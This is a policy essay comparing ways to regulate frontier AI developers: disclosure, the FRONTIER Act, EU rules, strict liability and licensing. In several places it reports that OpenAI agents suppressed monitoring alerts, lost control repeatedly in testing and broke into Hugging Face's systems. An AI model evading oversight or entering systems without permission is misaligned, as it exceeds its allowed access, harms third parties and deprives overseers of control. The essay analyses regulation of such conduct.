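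California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on older laws. His office opened an investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles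 out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The suit shows how disclosure can help a plaintiff. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's published findings that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He argues that these findings make the company's assurances about safety deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he also complains OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. A voluntary system punishes whoever is most open, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory. But the present laws would not have compelled most of what OpenAI published.

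### What a prospectus leaves out

Companies that sell shares to the American public have had to disclose their risks for much longer. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose criminals used a model to do $1 billion of damage to hospitals, and the developer expected to pay $50 million in settlements and lose no customers. If the developer were worth $1 trillion, a reasonable investor could ignore that loss, which is 0.005 percent of the company's value. The hospitals would bear the other $950 million, but a prospectus is written for investors.

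Investors can enforce the rules by suing. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can seek their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Lawyers respond by warning of everything they can think of, which protects the company but makes it hard for readers to tell likely dangers from remote ones. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the filing presents harms such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to the company. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

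Chakravorti, a dean at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", describing the harm its products could do to everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have assembled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. One entry concerns a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, and another concerns a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. The statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders should want the statement too, because AI's productivity gains look larger than they are if nobody counts the cost of checking.

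He presents the idea as a natural extension of Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, whose statement to stockholders must already cover the people its conduct affects. But companies write candid prospectuses largely because buyers can sue over them, and nobody could sue over the second document unless a legislature gave them the right. Some of the register's examples would also be hard to assign to one company, such as the Dutch fraud algorithm, which was in use before Anthropic existed. A useful statement would need to answer a narrower question, such as how many times a company's agents entered systems without permission during the year.

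### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known precedent for mandatory risk disclosure is the US Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law that made factories report how many pounds of listed chemicals they released each year. The law set no limit on the releases. The government published the first figures in 1989.

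Reported releases fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, according to *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (Fung and O'Rourke, 2000). Investors seem to have noticed the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

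It is uncertain how much of the 45 percent fall was due to disclosure. Every large factory in the covered industries had to start reporting at once, so researchers have no comparison group and no national figures from before the law. Other policies may explain some of the fall, since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and, from 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency persuaded many companies to promise cuts in 17 of the chemicals. Releases may also have fallen less than the reports suggest. A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical than the reporting threshold drops out of the data while still releasing it, and Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that the cuts factories reported did not always match what air monitors measured.

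A study of drinking water is stronger evidence for disclosure. Federal rules in the late 1990s made water suppliers report contamination to customers every year, but only the larger suppliers had to mail the report to each household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) compared suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30 to 44 percent. Households usually can't change their water supplier, so complaints to local officials or the managers' embarrassment probably caused the reduction.

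AI disclosure lacks the common measures that both programmes had. A pound of benzene is the same in Ohio and Texas, and a water violation means exceeding a legal limit. Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a customer who read five frameworks could not easily rank the companies. Pollution also happens every day, whereas a developer that skips its tests may have nothing bad to report for years.

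### Facts for boards and signals for buyers

If company law stops a board from waiting, disclosure gives the directors a published risk assessment to cite to justify a delay. Under *Caremark*, the board must also monitor the company's compliance with SB 53, so directors who never ask whether the company follows its own framework now risk a stockholder suit. But disclosure does not change whose interests directors serve, so it helps little where the harm would fall only on outsiders.

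If competition is what keeps a board from showing restraint, disclosure helps only where customers or investors reward safety. Investors have given little sign of doing so, since the break-ins did not stop Anthropic's share sale or OpenAI's plans to raise money. They may have approved of how the companies responded, or expected the profits to outweigh the accidents. Business customers have a more direct interest in safety, because an agent that breaks into other companies' systems could also misbehave in theirs.

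Disclosure could also let developers monitor one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms find it easier to go slowly together when neither can hide its progress. Summaries of what developers are doing with unreleased models would help most, but under both laws developers submit those to the state in confidence.

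## Industry-wide safety mandates

Under a safety mandate, officials can forbid a release until the model meets a standard that also applies to every rival developer, whereas a disclosure law leaves the developer to decide whether its safety staff get another three months for testing.

### From a standard to a changed decision

A legislature or agency sets a standard, such as the largest acceptable chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Someone tests the model against that standard, and someone independent of the developer checks the result. Officials then penalise developers whose models fall short. The mandate works if the prospect of testing and penalties leads developers to delay models that would fail.

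Suppose waiting costs a developer $500 million, and the penalty for releasing a model that breaks the standard is $2 billion. Punishment requires four steps: the standard must cover the danger, the tests must find it, the checker must report it, and officials must impose the penalty. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of punishment is about 41 percent and the expected penalty is about $820 million, so the developer waits. But if the checker depends on the developer's fees and reports only one problem in ten, the expected penalty drops to about $100 million and the developer releases the model. Even if the other three steps never failed, the expected penalty would be only $200 million.

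The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 has no penalties. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Safety assessments are also becoming less reliable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that as models become more powerful, it is harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do.

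### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American attempt to build the whole chain is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce to write the rules. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

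| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
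| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". But the upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending. A developer that had spent $20 billion and had $4 billion in revenue would fall outside the top tier, and one with no revenue would not need a safety framework. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

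The bill would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which California considered outside its own reporting rule. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, but does not define the phrase. After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

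### What the outside checkers would look for

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings. A company whose framework promised little could pass easily, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, developed and promoted this approach. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

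That standard could allow a great deal of danger. Suppose a model is expected to bring the world $50 billion in benefits but carries a 4 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $40 billion, so on a natural reading the model passes. Now suppose three more months of testing would cost $500 million and halve the risk, reducing the expected cost to the public by $20 billion. The developer could still skip the testing, because the model had already passed. A better standard would also require any further precaution that is worth its cost.

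After an unfavourable report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the problems, and the verification organisation would then have seven days to judge the answer. The bill would fine a very large developer for withholding access, missing these deadlines or misleading the government. It sets no express fine for refusing to make the recommended changes, though the Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill that gap.

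The checks could come after a release. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the sponsors' June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. The July bill added emergency powers but still has no routine review before release. Reports every six months could also arrive late, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

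### Who hires the checker

The developer would choose and pay its verification organisation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this matters. Polluting factories had to hire their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

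The FRONTIER Act tries to protect the independence of verification organisations by other means. Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. Licensed organisations lose the licence if models they have approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had found the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. But an organisation with only three or four possible clients would know that it could lose one of them by issuing a severe report. The government could adopt the Gujarat method by assigning the organisations itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

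The organisations would also be largely immune from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small organisation could hardly accept this work if one mistake exposed it to billions of dollars in claims. But with this immunity, the main discipline on the organisations would be the risk of losing their licences, which depends on officials being willing to revoke them.

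It is also unclear when verification would begin. Developers already in the top tier would have one year to comply after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the verification requirement would never take effect.

### The power to stop a model

The strongest part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

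The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding of danger. Orders would also cover later models trained largely on the outputs of a suspended one, so a developer could not avoid a suspension by retraining the model under another name.

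Ninety days is almost exactly what the safety staff asked for, but the staff would get it only if the danger were imminent. For lesser breaches, the penalties seem too small to buy three months of waiting:

- Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Over 90 days that comes to $90 million, against the $500 million that waiting costs in the example. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would be harder for a rich company to treat as an expense.
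- Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. People who defied one deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would not oblige the Secretary to act on a referral, and the Secretary serves under Trump, who has encouraged the industry's "self-policing". A Secretary with a grudge against a company might also misuse the power. The bill guards against this with hearings, court review and a rule that no federal official, including the president, may use any other power to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A separate House bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

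### State laws and the bill's prospects

In exchange for these duties, the July text would override state rules on outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The text would also override California's 2026 auditing laws where they require outside checks on how developers handle catastrophic risks.

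The override has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and complete the first audit. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rule up to a year before a federal one replaced it. Lawyers might also dispute whether the phrase "new substantive obligations" covers SB 53, which is already in force. The bill would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's attorney general could still bring a suit like his current one against OpenAI.

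The bill's override of state laws has become the main dispute over it. The June draft limited the override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text is narrower but has no end date. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), CCIA head Matt Schruers argued for a single national standard, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

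A national standard makes competition between American developers equally fair whether it is strict or lax. If it is lax and overrides state laws, states cannot require more, and only Congress can correct it. A federal minimum that states can exceed is safer while nobody knows which tests work, but courts would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

The bill has made little progress. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" that month but no AI legislation. The bill appears to have had no hearing since the November elections, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027.

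Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by 1 December. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. A mandate that Trump opposes would still need many Republican votes, because Democrats will not have the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills or the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

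### Europe's duties and Amodei's proposal

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Suppliers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source suppliers. Suppliers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

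The law does not specify a maximum risk. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, but developers who sign it largely write their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law but can show its compliance in another way.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter American system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He acknowledges that Anthropic had favoured transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, because mandates imposed earlier might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He argues that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first held back from wide release, showed that the dangers had become concrete enough for binding rules. He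 bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | EU AI Act | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies that earn and spend more | General-purpose models, with heavier duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | Models above a computing threshold |
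| What the developer must achieve | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | High safety standards for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Who checks | Private organisations licensed by the government | The developer itself; the Commission may run its own evaluations | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises and inspects |
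| When officials can intervene | When catastrophe is imminent, including during training | When a supplier fails its duties or a model poses a serious systemic risk; they can demand its withdrawal | When tests show unacceptable risk, before or after release |
| Largest fines | $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The essay names none |

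The European fine is the only one in the table that increases with a company's revenue. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.8 billion, more than three times the assumed cost of the delay.

Amodei's plan fits the three-month example best, because a model that failed the tests could not go on sale. But a check at release would not have stopped the July attack, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The FRONTIER Act covers testing, though its emergency power would help only if somebody recognised the danger in time.

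Aviation also shows the danger of relying on companies to check their own products. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies at first, because they have most of the expertise. Amodei wants the regulator's power to block releases to be limited to the four named risks and protected against political favouritism. A government could go further and license the developers themselves, so it could supervise their conduct between releases.

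Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic already tests for these dangers, so a common rule would raise its costs less than those of a less careful rival. That does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic's promise to back it with substantial money is what one would expect, under the market account, from a company that wants to be careful but fears going first.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

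A perfectly enforced mandate can still do harm if the standard is too low and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a model with a regulator and two firms. One firm, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it, for instance into a tool for doctors. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist chooses how much safety and performance to build in, and the specialist adds more.

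A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished tool earns each of two firms $4 million, whichever firm supplied it. Supplying one unit costs a firm $1 million, two units cost $4 million, and three cost $9 million. With no rule, each firm supplies two units, because a third would cost another $5 million and bring in only $4 million. The tool has four units of safety, and each firm makes $12 million after costs.

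Now the regulator requires 3.5 units in the finished tool and makes only the specialist responsible. The generalist can supply nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends $12.25 million to earn $14 million, which is just worthwhile. The generalist earns $14 million and spends nothing, so it does better than before. The rule has lowered the tool's safety from 4 units to 3.5. A minimum below 3 would have changed nothing, and one somewhat above 4 would have raised safety.

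A demanding rule for both firms does much better. If the generalist must supply four units of safety and the finished tool must have eight, each firm spends $16 million and earns $32 million. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from $12 million to $16 million. Neither firm would have spent this much without the rule, because the other would have collected half the benefit of its extra spending.

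The result depends on safety earning revenue. If customers paid nothing for it, neither firm would supply any voluntarily, so even a weak rule would raise safety. Doctors will pay for a tool that doesn't invent drug doses, but they are much less likely to pay extra to stop criminals from using the same model to attack a hospital in another country. Weak rules are therefore more likely to backfire for ordinary product faults than for the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act covers.

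The model still supports putting duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their AI. The FRONTIER Act's override would leave states free to regulate those companies but limit what states could require of developers on catastrophic risk. If the federal duties on developers were weak, that combination could produce the model's bad case wherever customers pay for safety.

### Strict liability

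A legislature could avoid choosing a safety standard by making developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. A hospital suing a developer would then need to show only that the model caused the damage, whereas ordinary negligence law would also require it to show that the developer was careless. The rule would treat competitors alike, since each would pay for the harm its own models caused.

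Suppose skipping the three months of tests adds a 1 in 10 chance of $10 billion in damage to hospitals. The expected damages are $1 billion and the delay costs $500 million, so the developer waits, although no official has told it which tests to run. The approach is attractive mainly because it gives the developer, which knows more about its model than any regulator, a reason to use that knowledge.

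The calculation changes when the harm is larger than the company's worth. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is again $1 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it releases the model. Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot pay in full takes too little care, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property.

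Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, the developer would pay punitive damages based on the larger risk. An incident like the Hugging Face attack might qualify. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred, and it would have no better way to do this than a regulator. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislatures would have to change the law.

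Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms, and insurers might insist on safety tests. But insurers can fail too, and they would not cover losses of $10 trillion. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after an accident, but it also limits their total liability.

Causation is another obstacle. If criminals used several models to attack a hospital, the hospital might never discover which one had found the weakness in its computers. A developer it sued would also argue that the criminals, not the model, had caused the damage. A statute could settle that argument in advance, but the hospital might still be unable to show which model was responsible.

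Strict liability suits frequent harms that a developer can afford to pay for, while a mandate is better suited to rare disasters, where damages would come too late or exceed what the company could pay. A legislature can use both. The FRONTIER Act's override of state law does not cover compensation for harm, so a state could make developers strictly liable even if Congress passed the July text unchanged.

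## Licensing AI developers like banks and utilities

Bank regulators judge the company, whereas officials enforcing a safety mandate judge a model. Bank regulators decide who may run a bank, send examiners into it for as long as it stays open, and can close it. If Congress treated AI developers the same way, a company would need a licence to build frontier models and could lose it for careless conduct, even if every model it had sold had passed its tests.

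### Licensing the company or approving the model

The Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs one by one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury, licenses banks and mostly leaves them to design their own accounts and loans. A government can also license companies and approve products, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies airlines and aircraft designs.

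Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI regulation should start with the company. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks, because the developer of a widely used model must constantly watch for people trying to defeat its safeguards. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system. The July attack on Hugging Face fits their argument, since OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, which a rule about releases would not have covered.

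Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They prefer this to a threshold based on computing power, which can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

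A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold, but banking law already treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that small firms may one day build dangerous models too. They also leave open what the covered companies would have to do, which could range from disclosure, to having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the operating licences and continuous inspections used in nuclear power.

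### How a bank charter works

A group that wants to open a national bank applies to the Comptroller for a charter, or licence. Officials investigate the proposed directors, executives and large shareholders, and can reject people with a history of fraud or mismanagement. After the bank opens, a company that wants 25 percent of its voting shares needs permission from the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

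The owners must also supply capital, their own money, to absorb losses. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $5 billion in capital can lose $5 billion before its depositors or their insurer lose anything. Examiners usually inspect a bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanent teams of examiners. Since 1991, regulators have had to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. A bank that drops below one level must limit its growth and submit a recovery plan. If its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, officials must normally close it within 90 days. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, then takes over and usually sells the bank to a healthier one.

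In return, the FDIC insures each customer's deposits up to $250,000, and the bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. Few people would leave their savings in an uninsured bank, so losing this protection would cost a bank far more than obeying its examiners.

### How a utility licence works

An electricity company typically needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity from a state commission before it can serve an area or build a large plant. To get one, it must show that the public needs the service. It then has a duty to serve every customer in its territory on fair terms. In return, the commission keeps competitors out and sets prices that cover the company's reasonable costs plus a return on its investment.

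Suppose a utility has invested $10 billion, the commission allows a 9 percent annual return, and running costs are $3 billion a year. The utility may collect $3.9 billion a year from its customers. If it spends another $500 million a year on safety and the commission accepts the expense, it may collect $4.4 billion. Customers cover the added expense and no rival can undercut the utility, so the market limit in the restraint formula almost disappears.

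But a utility's price formula also gives a company a reason to invest more than it needs, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962, because the company's allowed profit depends on its investment. An AI developer's main investment is in computing, so the formula would encourage it to add more.

### Which conditions would suit AI

| Condition | What it would mean for an AI developer | Where the comparison fails |
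|---|---|---|
| Fit owners and managers (banks) | Officials approve directors, founders and large investors | A fraud conviction is easy to check, but poor judgment about AI risk is not |
| Capital (banks) | The company holds money or insurance to pay victims | The worst accidents could cost more than any company owns |
| Examination (banks) | Inspectors see training runs, internal tests and unreleased models | Bank examiners rely on common accounting rules, and AI has few common measures |
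| Corrective action (banks) | Warning signs trigger automatic limits on training or release | No single number does the work of a capital ratio |
| Withdrawal (banks) | Officials stop the company and move its customers elsewhere | The customers would go to a rival that may be no safer |
| Certificate of need (utilities) | The company shows that the public needs a larger model | Nobody can forecast the need for an ability that does not exist yet |
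| Duty to serve (utilities) | The company accepts every lawful customer on equal terms | Restraint sometimes means refusing customers |
| Protected market and regulated prices (utilities) | Customers pay for safety work through approved prices | Developers compete, and the formula rewards them for building |

The fitness check would cover parties that a safety test does not, such as major shareholders. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so under a rule like the one for banks, it would have needed approval if its shares carried votes. Officials could have asked in advance what Microsoft would do in a dispute between OpenAI's board and staff.

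Examination is the licensing condition that AI companies have come closest to accepting. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. But Anthropic can ask these evaluators to leave, whereas obstructing a bank examiner is a federal crime.

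Corrective action would be harder to copy. A regulator might, for example, halt training after ten escapes from a test environment, but the developer that searched hardest for escapes would report the most. If a company reported five losses of control when OpenAI had reported more than 80, it might be safer or it might not have looked for them.

### What the state could offer in exchange

Banks and utilities got something in return for taking on these duties. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces this exchange back to medieval guilds and the first chartered companies, which received exclusive rights to a trade and gave the ruler taxes and other benefits. AI developers already sell their products without a licence, so a government that wants them to apply for one voluntarily has to offer something they lack.

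*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers, who could choose whether to apply. Each body would set security and safety standards and audit the developers it certified every year. A certified developer could not be sued when a customer misused its model to harm someone else. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing.

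Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and similar protection covers electricity and railways. He points out that these industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America. But their regulation is compulsory, whereas his scheme for AI developers would be optional. The protection would also limit the public's right to sue. If criminals used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have no claim against the developer unless it could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.

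Developers will also seek certification only if the legal protection saves them more than certification costs. If certification requires three more months of testing at a cost of $500 million, a developer that expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $200 million will not seek it. Lawsuits might cost even less than that, since victims would struggle to show which model the criminals had used. Ball suggests an optional limit that would end full protection above a set level of damage, perhaps $500 million. This would leave developers exposed to liability for the largest disasters, but it would make certification less attractive.

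A legislature could instead replace the hospital's lawsuit with a compensation fund that licensed developers pay for. Ball notes that the federal vaccine-injury programme delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury lawsuits. Licensed developers could also receive other privileges, such as government contracts, freedom from conflicting state laws and faster permits for data centres.

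Hadfield's registration plan, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, uses access to customers instead. A developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country, but would not have to meet any safety standard. It would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, which tests it had run and what it knew about the risks.

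Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a new employee may work in the country. A hospital's software might check the registration each time it used the model. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and paying customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Registration would need fewer inspectors than bank charters do, because thousands of buyers would do the checking. It would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were inside OpenAI and there was no buyer to check their registration.

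A compulsory licence doesn't have to come with any other privilege, because permission to operate is valuable enough to make developers comply. For a developer worth $1 trillion, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its whole business is an expected loss of $1 billion, twice the assumed cost of the three-month delay. Fines of $1 million a day would be far smaller. But the threat of revoking a licence only works if the developer believes officials would carry it out.

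### Licensing bills in Congress

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale and take licences away from companies that broke its rules. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of powerful general-purpose models.

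Congress has not passed such a system, and later bills have focused on models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate, would have created a Commerce Department office to review models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The office would have checked before deployment whether a model could help with weapons or hacking. The bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so it would not have required a review before internal use. It expired with that Congress about two weeks after it was introduced.

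Hawley and Blumenthal's framework included a licensing body, but their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) replaced it with a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026 and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

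The American AI Security Act is the most specific plan for government review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial change, a developer would have to give it to the National Security Agency. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could assist serious cyberattacks or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

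The 60-day wait is two-thirds as long as the safety staff wanted, and it would apply to every covered developer. A developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline, so a short-staffed NSA would let models through without finishing its reviews. The plan would also bring back the question of which changes count as substantial, which Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid by regulating companies. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

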